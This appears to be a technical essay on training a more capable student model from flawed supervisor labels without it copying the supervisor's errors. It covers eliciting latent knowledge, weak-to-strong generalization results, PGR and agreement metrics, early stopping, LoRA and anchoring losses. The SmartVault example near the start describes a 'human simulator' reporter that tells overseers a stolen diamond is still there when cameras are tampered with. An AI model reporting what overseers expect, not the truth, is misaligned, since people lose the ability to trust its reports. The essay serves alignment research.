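# Training methods that push a model toward the truth instead of imitating its supervisor

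## How a student trained on flawed labels can learn the truth or learn its supervisor

Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a much smaller set of examples with answers attached, so that it performs a particular task, such as judging whether a statement is true or which of two chatbot replies is better. The answers, called labels, come from people or from another model. Developers can usually treat the labels as correct. AI safety research also considers the case where they can't, because the model being trained (the student) is more capable than the person or model that supplies its labels (the supervisor). Some of those labels will be wrong, and no one can tell which.

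A student trained on flawed labels may learn the intended task and answer correctly even where the supervisor errs, or it may learn to predict the supervisor, mistakes included. The two students give the same answers wherever the supervisor is right, but the imitator also matches the supervisor's labels where they are wrong. Scoring students against those labels therefore favors the imitator.

### The diamond and the camera

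*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration of this problem. It describes a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many sensors and actuators. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for plans whose footage they would judge to be good.

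Some plans end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera, but the footage looks perfect. The predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. So the designers add a second output, the reporter, that uses the same computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it also answers correctly about scenes that people cannot follow.

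Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator", which corresponds to the student that reports the truth, converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator", which corresponds to the student that imitates its supervisor, uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person watching would conclude. The two agree on the simple scenes, but when a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

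The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is to find a training strategy that produces the translator. Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, rejecting a strategy if it yields the simulator in one plausible scenario. Training on flawless labels fails this standard, because both reporters fit the labels equally well and the labels don't determine which one training will find. If a human mislabels even one example, the simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues still left labelling errors to an appendix, because they saw many promising ways to reduce or tolerate them and thought the tie under perfect labels was the more fundamental obstacle.

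### What the loss rewards

A little arithmetic shows why errors favour the imitator. Fine-tuning adjusts the student to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which penalizes it for putting low probability on the label it was given. Suppose that on some input the supervisor answers "yes" with probability q and the student with probability p. The student's expected loss there is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

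which is smallest when p = q. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the student that minimizes the loss is a copy of the supervisor.

The harm from flawed labels depends on the kind of error. Suppose a supervisor always sees the right answer but presses the wrong button at random a tenth of the time. The best-fitting student then gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the truth is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no", so rounding its output gives the truth every time. But if a supervisor says the diamond is there whenever a good fake is on the pedestal, the error is systematic, or predictable from the input, and the best-fitting student repeats it with full confidence.

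Fine-tuning data is limited in practice, so it matters how much extra complexity a student needs to learn the supervisor's errors. Suppose a student sees 10,000 labels, of which 1,000 are systematic mistakes. On each mistake, a truth-reporting student that puts 90% on the right answer incurs log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more loss than an imitator that puts 90% on the supervisor's answer. Over the whole set, the imitator's loss is about 2,200 units lower, but it may need extra complexity to predict when the supervisor will err. If we treat training, very roughly, as a trade-off between fit and simplicity, it favors the imitator when the reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity. More data or more errors make the reduction larger. An easily predicted supervisor makes the added complexity smaller, and if imitating the supervisor is simpler than reporting the truth, training favors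 the imitator even when the labels contain no errors.

Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about a margin of error. If training favours the honest reporter when labels are perfect, it will still favour that reporter when labels are slightly imperfect, and the less data the reporter needs, the higher the error rate it can tolerate. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. This bound is cautious, and human labellers would find it very hard to meet.

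### Why limited data can help

Experiments on language models support the claim about data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) trained students on the output probabilities of other models, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A student larger than its supervisor could beat it at predicting real text, but only while the data was limited. With enough tokens, the student's loss rose again until it matched the supervisor's. Their explanation is that the larger model can represent whatever function the smaller one computes, and learns that function once it has seen enough of the smaller model's outputs. They add that this explains why the student ends up matching its supervisor, but not why it ever does better.

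*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor in linear regression. The supervisor estimates p coefficients from noisy data. The student, a linear model of the same form, receives m new inputs labeled with the supervisor's predictions and takes the smallest coefficients that fit those labels perfectly. When m is less than p, the labels determine the student's coefficients in only m directions, and the student loses the rest of what the supervisor learned. If the lost part contained more noise than signal, the student is more accurate than the supervisor. With very few labels, the student can lose too much signal. Once m reaches p, the student can recover the supervisor's coefficients exactly, including their noise.

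So a student can improve on its supervisor without greater capacity or a special training rule. But in a second model, where the student has more features than the supervisor, Zeinalpour and Najafi find conditions in which the number of features is the limiting factor and more labels help, so fewer labels are not always better. Both models are also easier cases than the SmartVault, because the supervisor's errors come from random noise in its own training data. In practice, supervisors often have biases in one direction, such as correlations tied to demographic groups, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier work generally assumed clean data.

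Pretraining is the other reason for hope, and probably the larger one. If a pretrained student already represents whether a sentence is grammatical or a piece of code does what its user asked, it doesn't have to learn the task from the labels. The labels need only indicate which of its existing features to use. The hope is then that fine-tuning picks up the truth more readily than the supervisor's quirks.

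### Small models supervising large ones

Testing that hope requires a supervisor weaker than its student and a way to check the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) uses a small model in place of the human supervisor. Its procedure has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, the correct labels, using half of the dataset. This model is the supervisor. Record its accuracy on test items, then have it label the other half of the dataset. Its answers are the weak labels.
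2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. There were three groups of tasks. The first was 22 language benchmarks on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into balanced yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 50%. In the second, the model had to give the best first move in chess puzzles. In the third, reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred, on data that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

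Burns and colleagues summarize each run with a fraction they call the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 82% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from 2026, human researchers tuning four earlier methods reached a PGR of 0.23 on one pair of models, and AI agents then reached 0.97.

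PGR is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling scores are close, because its denominator is small. With scores of 88% and 90%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5. The ceiling also isn't a true maximum, because a small model fine-tuned on ground truth gets some items right that the large one misses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. On items where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They estimated that combining the two models' knowledge could raise accuracy about three points above the usual ceiling.

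### What plain fine-tuning recovered

The baseline in the 2023 experiments is naive fine-tuning, which trains the student to match the weak labels without discouraging imitation. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of student and supervisor sizes, but the margins varied widely.

On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap. PGR rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor, and the median was only about 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On chess puzzles, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but was near zero for the smallest supervisors. Some large students did worse on the puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

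Reward modelling gave the poorest results, with a PGR usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. It is also the task closest to how developers train assistants, with human judgements of quality as the labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

An experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that a student can contain more of the truth than its answers show. The experiment used ground truth labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On the original pretrained model, the probe averaged 72% accuracy across a subset of the language tasks. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the probe reached 78%, which was noticeably better than the student's own answers and close to the 82% from full fine-tuning on ground truth. Training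 on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's activations. Because the probe needed ground truth labels, it is a diagnostic tool and can't serve as a training method by itself.

### Counting copied mistakes

Accuracy and PGR measure how often a student is right, so they don't distinguish mistakes copied from the supervisor from other mistakes. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 70% and the student scores 82%. On 100 yes-or-no items, the student might match the supervisor on all 70 items the supervisor got right and copy 18 of its 30 mistakes. Or it could copy only 6 of those mistakes and make 12 mistakes on items the supervisor got right. The PGR is 0.6 in both cases.

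| | Copies 18 mistakes | Copies 6 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| PGR | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agreement with supervisor, all items | 88% | 64% |
| Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes | 60% | 20% |

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer, distinguishes these cases. A student that always reported the truth would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70% of items. Agreement above 70% can come only from shared mistakes. Agreement on the items the supervisor gets wrong is the clearest measure, since a good student should agree with the supervisor on the rest.

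Two models can share some mistakes by chance, so Goel and colleagues start from a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people. It takes the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. For the supervisor and student above, the expected share is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.63. The student that copied 18 mistakes scores 0.68, and the one that copied 6 scores 0.03, which is close to the score expected of a model with no connection to the supervisor.

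A student may also share its supervisor's mistake because the item is too hard for it, which the ceiling model helps to check. Goel and colleagues found that their students correctly answered 71.9% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. They trained these students with an added term that rewards confidence in their own answers, so this isn't the naive baseline. The other 28% of items are the best candidates for real imitation, because the student had the capacity to answer correctly but gave the supervisor's wrong answer.

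In the 2023 experiments, naive students consistently agreed with their supervisors at high rates, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so they were copying some errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, they also copied more errors as training went on. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them and were trained to match its labels. This trend held for language tasks, chess and reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least from the limited data of a fine-tuning run.

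Theory and later measurements fit that reading. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarizes a series of proofs in which the student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's before training (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. When those differences are held fixed, it shrinks to −0.35, which is still significant.

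### Two reasons the results may flatter

The first of two warnings Burns and colleagues give about their own experiment is that future supervisors may be easier to imitate. GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically teach it to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model, but pretraining on human text does teach a model to predict what people will write, including their mistakes. A future student with human supervisors may therefore already be able to predict their errors, and fine-tuning might need to do little more than elicit that ability. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, imitation would require far less learning but bring the same benefit. The reassuring trend with size could then reverse, since larger models predict people better.

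I think this is the more serious of the two.

Researchers have at least partly tested the second warning, pretraining leakage. The pretraining data probably included questions much like those in the language benchmarks, with their answers, so the students had already trained on examples of people doing these tasks well. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of superhuman knowledge, so that knowledge might be harder to draw out.

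Burns and colleagues tested this on image recognition. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%. The students were linear probes on DINO models, which learn from images without labels, so their pretraining included no classification answers. With AlexNet's labels, the probe on the larger DINO model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. A smaller DINO model recovered 0.58 of a narrower gap. Leaked answers therefore can't fully explain the gains. The test doesn't address the first warning, though, because DINO has no more practice at imitating AlexNet than GPT-4 has at imitating a small language model.

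### Where a method can act

Naive fine-tuning leaves the choice between truth and imitation to the data and to whatever the student already represents. A training method can try to tilt that choice at several places:

- **The loss:** add a term for something other than matching the weak labels, such as confidence or logical consistency.
- **The weights:** limit how far fine-tuning can move the student from its pretrained state, or stop before it has absorbed the errors.
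- **The internal features:** find and remove the ones that identify the supervisor or predict its mistakes.
- **The inputs:** withhold the evidence that misled the supervisor, or tell the student who labelled each example.
- **The labels' source:** draw labels from several supervisors whose errors differ.

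## Stopping training early and limiting what fine-tuning can change

Early stopping ends fine-tuning before the student fully fits the supervisor's labels. A capacity limit lets training run to the end but restricts how much it can change the network. Both methods rely on the student learning the truth before it learns the supervisor's errors. Researchers call a pretrained model's features salient if fine-tuning picks them up more readily than others. If the truth is more salient than the errors, a little training or a small change to the weights should capture most of the truth and few of the errors.

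### The order of learning in a linear model

A linear model makes the idea exact. Suppose the student predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. The features average zero and are uncorrelated, and the strength s of a feature is its variance. The student's coefficients start at zero, and gradient descent reduces half the squared difference between the student's output and the supervisor's. With step size η, each step closes a fraction ηs of the gap between the student's coefficient and the supervisor's. After t steps the student has learned this fraction of the supervisor's coefficient:

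1 − (1 − ηs)^t

This example uses η = 0.1 and two features. One indicates the truth and has strength 1. The other is irrelevant and has strength 0.05, but the supervisor mistakenly relies on it.

| Step | Truth learned (strength 1) | Error learned (strength 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 5% |
| 30 | 96% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 39% |
| 600 | nearly 100% | 95% |

If the supervisor gives both features a coefficient of 1, when the right values are 1 and 0, its mean squared error is 0.05. The student's error is about 0.003 at step 30 but climbs back to 0.045 by step 600.

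If the strengths are swapped, so that the mistake has strength 1 and the truth 0.05, the student has learned 96% of the mistake and 14% of the truth by step 30. Its mean squared error has risen from 0.05 before training to about 0.95, so it would have been best not to train at all.

A penalty on large coefficients has a similar effect. With a penalty of size λ, the student ends up with a fraction s/(s + λ) of each of the supervisor's coefficients, however long it trains. In the original example, λ = 0.04 keeps 96% of the truth but also 56% of the error, so the penalty separates the two less sharply than stopping at step 30 does. The penalty also fails in the same way when the strengths are swapped.

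Burns and colleagues deliberately created the unfavorable case in a language model by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR of naive fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. In another experiment, they kept the supervisor's error rate fixed and changed which items had wrong labels. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, an easy pattern to learn, students copied the errors much faster than they copied a small model's natural mistakes. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

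### Overfitting within the first pass

Burns and colleagues found that a student model can overfit before it has seen any training example twice. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Overfitting usually comes from memorizing examples seen many times, but here the student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

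To measure the damage, they compared the student at the end of training with the same student at the point where it scored best against ground truth. On the language tasks, stopping at that point raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the end of training, and by about 10 points over stopping where the student agreed best with held-out weak labels. On reward modeling, the gain over the end of training was only about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value.

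The naive results on language tasks in the previous section already used early stopping based on weak labels, so the 10 points are the further gain that better timing could have added. For the largest gaps between student and supervisor, that further gain was about 15 points, and adding a loss term that rewards confidence reduced it to about 5.

Choosing a better stopping point helps much less in reward modeling, where naive fine-tuning reached a PGR of only around 0.1. Burns and colleagues got a larger gain by making the truth more salient before fine-tuning, first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations without any preference labels. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, and stopping at the ideal point as well brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the gain may be leakage, since people or stronger models could have written some of the replies.

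### Choosing when to stop without the answers

Burns and colleagues call stopping on ground truth "cheating", because the method is meant for cases where no one has the correct labels. A developer with enough correct labels to find the peak could also train on them, so a practical stopping rule has to use something other than correct labels.

The simplest substitute is agreement with weak labels that the developer has held back from training. Agreement falls when the student starts to memorize individual labels, so stopping at that point limits ordinary overfitting. But the held-out labels contain the supervisor's systematic errors too, and copying those errors raises agreement. A developer who follows this rule can therefore keep training while the student is learning the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, the rule captured about a third of the possible gain.

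A developer could also choose the number of training steps in advance, using similar tasks with known answers. This works only if the supervisor makes similar errors on both sets of tasks, because the experiment with the longest prompts shows that a model picks up easily learned errors much earlier in training.

A small set of trusted labels is another option, but it gives a noisy estimate of accuracy. With 400 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about two points. If the supervisor and ceiling are ten points apart, that error equals 20 points of PGR, which is more than the whole gain from ideal stopping. The trusted labels are also likely to cover questions that people find easy, while the student may be copying errors on the hard ones.

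### Limiting the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to limit what fine-tuning can change. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights. LoRA freezes that matrix, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA update of rank 8 adjusts 65,536 and can change the layer's output in at most eight independent directions.

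Burns and colleagues tried a range of ranks and found no improvement over naive fine-tuning. They also tried stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Neither helped significantly. Training a linear probe on the frozen network before fine-tuning all the layers, which is meant to protect pretrained features from damage, didn't help significantly either.

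They describe these tests as preliminary and not fully tuned. They suggest that one reason for the results is that their students were already bad at fitting the supervisor's errors, which left less for a limit to prevent. This can't be the full explanation, because ideal stopping would still have added 10 points on the language tasks. Limits might matter more for a student that can fit its supervisor well, as a future model with human supervisors might.

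Another possible reason is that these methods limit the size of a change but not its content. If the pretrained network already represents the feature behind the supervisor's mistake, a rank-8 update has ample capacity to connect that feature to the answer. LoRA would then favor the truth only if learning the mistake required a larger change than learning the truth, which again depends on which is more salient.

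A linear probe is a stricter limit because it leaves the whole network frozen. In the probe experiment described earlier, the probe reached only 72% accuracy even with ground truth labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the network on weak labels first raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, closing 60% of the gap, and a strict limit would have prevented that useful change too.

Burns and colleagues propose fine-tuning on weak labels to bring out the concept, then using a simple probe to extract it. But even a linear probe can imitate flawed labels. In one of their experiments, the supervisor was a probe that saw only some of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. When they instead placed the same number of errors at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

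### When the student has unlimited labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives one general explanation of why a capable student might fail to fit its supervisor's errors. Roughly, if mislabeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student is a kind of model that treats neighbors alike, it can't fit the wrong labels without failing to fit many correct ones. The explanation applies only if the finished student has this property, and the paper doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a student. Later work analyzes the training itself, in models simple enough for proofs.

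*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second. The student is much wider than its supervisor but otherwise similar. As in the linear example, the student learns strong directions first, so stopping early keeps it from learning the supervisor's errors in the weak ones.

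The proof assumes that the truth lies in the strong directions, that the supervisor has fitted it as well as its width allows, and that the student has unlimited weak labels. Under these assumptions, early stopping is essential because a student trained to convergence copies its supervisor. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error can't fall much below the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least about 0.01. This limit doesn't apply to a student whose output layer starts from pretrained weights.

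Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate when a student can reach that limit. They break the true function into patterns ranked by complexity, or degree. With d input dimensions, learning a degree-k pattern takes time proportional to d^(k+1). If d is 100, a degree-4 pattern takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a degree-2 pattern.

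A supervisor with d^α neurons can represent patterns of degree below α, and its errors are concentrated near degree α. The student should therefore stop training after it has learned the truth but before it reaches degree α. For example, if the truth has degree 2 and the supervisor has d^3 neurons, the error of a student that stops at the right time shrinks in proportion to 1/d² as d grows, compared with 1/d for the supervisor.

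A truth with several parts may not have a single ideal stopping time. In one example, the truth is mostly degree 2 with a tiny degree-4 part, and the supervisor, with d⁵ neurons, can represent both. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also learned the supervisor's degree-4 errors about the main part. The supervisor's error shrinks as 1/d³ and the student's as 1/d⁵, which is better but short of the ideal 1/d⁶. These results assume that the student is infinitely wide and that formulas derived for Gaussian features also describe the actual network. Oliveira and Paquette's simulations match the formulas closely.

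A penalty on large weights can serve the same purpose as early stopping in such networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, prove that a student with a suitable penalty can have a better scaling law than its supervisor, meaning its error falls faster as resources grow.

### Noisy supervisors and limited labels

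The supervisor in these networks is as good as its size allows. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) consider a supervisor that may be badly trained. The supervisor and student are linear models with the same features, each trained with its own penalty on large coefficients. The supervisor's ideal penalty is the variance of its label noise multiplied by the number of features per training example. With 1,000 features, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.4, the ideal penalty is 0.2.

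If the supervisor's penalty was 0.2 or more, no penalty lets the student do better than the supervisor. If it was smaller, the supervisor fitted some noise, and the student can remove part of that noise with a penalty of its own. When the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small penalty works. When it has fewer, the penalty must lie between a lower and an upper bound, and for some supervisors no penalty works.

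By analogy, limiting a student should help when human labelers are inconsistent, because it averages out their noise. It should help less when they apply a rule that is too simple, since further smoothing can't restore the distinctions they missed. A student could still beat its supervisor if its penalty suited the task better. Moniri and Hassani show that this can happen even when the supervisor has the ideal ordinary penalty.

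Zeinalpour and Najafi's student needs neither a penalty nor early stopping, because a shortage of labels already limits what it can copy. This is compatible with Medvedev and colleagues' result, because their student has unlimited labels and so needs some other limit.

Zeinalpour and Najafi disagree more directly with Moniri and Hassani about the information a student loses when it has fewer labels than coefficients. Moniri and Hassani treat this loss as harmful and use it to explain why the student needs a stronger penalty. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's account, the loss can make the student better.

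The two analyses assume different data. Moniri and Hassani's inputs vary equally in every direction, so no direction is stronger than another. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, the directions' strengths fall off as a power law. When the decline is gradual, with an exponent of at most 2, the student improves with any number of labels below the number of coefficients. When the decline is steeper, the student improves in only part of that range. Depending on the decline and the noise, the useful range can split in two, so that adding labels first helps, then hurts, then helps again.

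### Why overtraining can undo the gain

All these models have fixed features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun analyze a student that learns its own features. Each example is a simplified image made of patches, which can contain easy signals, hard signals or noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signals. It labels an example correctly if at least one easy signal is present and otherwise guesses. The student is a two-layer network that could use both kinds of signal.

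In their experiment, 40% of examples had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor scored 85.1%. They then trained students to fit different numbers of its labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them and did about as well as the supervisor.
- With 2,000 labels, it ended up better than the supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it was almost perfect early in training, but its accuracy then declined.

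They prove that, with plentiful data, the student at some point in training predicts the true label of every training example, including the mislabeled ones. In experiments, they also saw accuracy decline later, but they did not prove this. In similar runs, accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below.

Their explanation is that correct labels lose influence once the student has learned them. With the usual loss, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the student gives the answer opposite its label. If the student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on every example, each correct label has a pull of 0.01 and each wrong label has a pull of 0.99. If 15% of the labels are wrong, their total pull is about 17 times that of the correct ones, so further training mainly teaches the student the errors.

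The experiment also suggests a signal for when to stop training. When the student was almost perfect, it matched the weak labels on only about 85% of the training examples, because it disagreed wherever the supervisor was wrong. A developer who could estimate the supervisor's accuracy might stop when the student's agreement with the weak labels reaches that accuracy. But a student that copies some errors and misses some correct labels can have the same rate of agreement, so the signal is far from conclusive.

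A test on altered images of handwritten digits gives weaker support for the idea that there is an ideal number of labels. On average, students trained on 500 labels did 1.4 points worse than their supervisors, those trained on 1,000 did 2.4 points better, and those trained on 2,500 did only 0.7 points better. However, results varied by one to four points between runs.

### Features the supervisor lacks

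The theories also differ on whether a student can learn something that its supervisor can't represent. Oliveira and Paquette find that it can't in their networks. If the supervisor can't represent part of the truth, that part is missing from the labels, and no stopping time improves the student's error by more than a constant factor.

The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* learns hard signals that its supervisor can't use. It learns them from examples that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these examples correctly, and the student learns that the hard signal also predicts the label. The proof requires many more examples with both signals than with only the hard one. The student can't learn hard signals this way if they never appear with easy ones.

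Moniri and Hassani show that, in a nonlinear model, a student can learn an easy part of the task from its supervisor and keep a hard part that it already knew from pretraining. They analyze only one step of training and assume that the student starts with exact knowledge of the hard part.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes many training steps and assumes less knowledge. The student is a two-layer reward model, and the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task. Each part depends on a single direction among d input dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed that direction to a smaller space of s dimensions but hasn't identified it. The student generates its own inputs, nearly all within the space for the current task, and trains on the supervisor's scores for them.

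It finds the right direction in about s^(3/2) steps, however large d is. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner without the pretrained knowledge would need at least 10,000 examples. Features for other tasks also survive if those tasks have enough neurons. Awano and Suzuki present this as a justification for early stopping, which here protects the student's other abilities, whereas in the random-feature networks it prevents errors on the task itself.

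Awano and Suzuki's result has little bearing on a supervisor that is systematically wrong, because they assume that every neuron in the supervisor already points almost exactly in the true direction. The supervisor's remaining error also limits the student's guaranteed precision. They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward for the task can destroy features that resemble the target. But the inputs in that comparison come from all d dimensions, so we can't credit their method's advantage to the weak labels alone.

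## Anchoring the student to what it believed before fine-tuning

An anchor raises the student's loss when the student departs from what it would have answered before it saw any weak labels. It acts directly on the answers, whereas limits on the weights restrict how far fine-tuning can move the network without distinguishing between the answers it changes. "Belief" here means only the probability the model gives to an answer, which may differ from what the network represents internally.

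### A penalty for changing the answer

The most common anchor uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the pretrained model answers "yes" with probability p₀ and the student with probability p, then

KL(pretrained‖student) = p₀ log(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is zero when the two agree. It grows without limit as the student rules out an answer that the pretrained model considered possible. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model, runs it on every training input, and adds β times the divergence to the cross-entropy on the weak label q. The part of the total loss that depends on the student is

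−(q + βp₀) log p − (1 − q + β(1 − p₀)) log(1 − p).

This is 1 + β times an ordinary cross-entropy whose target is a weighted average of the label and the old belief. It is therefore smallest when

p = (q + βp₀)/(1 + β).

Suppose the supervisor gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 and the pretrained model gives it 0.8. With β = 0.5 the student gives it 0.47, and with β = 1 it gives 0.55. The student gives the true answer a probability above 0.5 only if β exceeds 2/3.

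Now suppose that the supervisor is right and gives the true answer 0.7, while the pretrained model gives it 0.2. The student is right only if β is below 2/3, so any β that corrects the supervisor's mistake in the first example overrides its correct label here. When the supervisor and the pretrained model disagree, the student follows whichever has the probability further from 0.5, after multiplying the pretrained model's distance by β. If the labels are plain yes-or-no answers, the supervisor's probability is always 0 or 1, and β would have to exceed 5/3 to correct the mistake in the first example.

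The formula treats each question separately. In a real network, training on one question's label also changes the answers to others, which can make even poor labels useful. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), one student, the open 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4% on five multiple-choice benchmarks before fine-tuning, while its supervisor scored 52.6%. An infinitely strong anchor would have kept the student at 79.4%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels without an anchor raised its score to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% it reached with correct labels.

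The benefit varied between models. OLMo2-13B also started far ahead of its supervisor, at 73.8% against 43.1%. But weak labels raised its score by less than a point, while correct labels raised it to 81.2%.

### Averaging the weights

A developer can also apply an anchor after training, by interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights:

θ = (1 − λ)θ(pretrained) + λθ(fine-tuned).

Moving a fine-tuned model's weights partway back to their pretrained values works well in some image models. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one set of bird photographs scored 91.1 on that set and 71.6 on another. When its weights were moved halfway back, it scored 91.5 and 82.3. More often, the developer has to give something up. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes interpolation between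 the two sets of weights as a trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data.

Neither experiment used weak labels, and the linear example from the previous section suggests caution. Interpolation shrinks every change by the same fraction, so it helps only if the starting point was good. In that example, the student's coefficients started at zero, so moving them halfway back after 600 steps halves both the truth and the error it has learned, and the mean squared error rises from 0.045 to about 0.26. If the coefficients had started at their true values, moving them halfway back would halve only the error, and the mean squared error would fall to about 0.011.

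Burns and colleagues kept an exponential moving average of the model's weights while training on weak labels, and saw no improvement. The pretrained weights soon make up very little of such an average. If it keeps 99% of its old value at each step, their share falls below 1% after 500 steps. The result is therefore only weak evidence about interpolation with the pretrained model.

### The confidence loss

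The best-known anchor for weak labels is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. It uses the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no, as a second label. Write h = 1 if the student's probability p is above a threshold t, and h = 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = (1 − α) CE(q, p) + α CE(h, p),

where CE(q, p) is the cross-entropy of the student's answer p against the label q. Cross-entropy is linear in its label, so this equals

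L = CE((1 − α)q + αh, p).

The target is the same kind of mixture as before, with α = β/(1 + β) and the rounded current answer in place of p₀. So α = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and α = 0.75 to β = 3.

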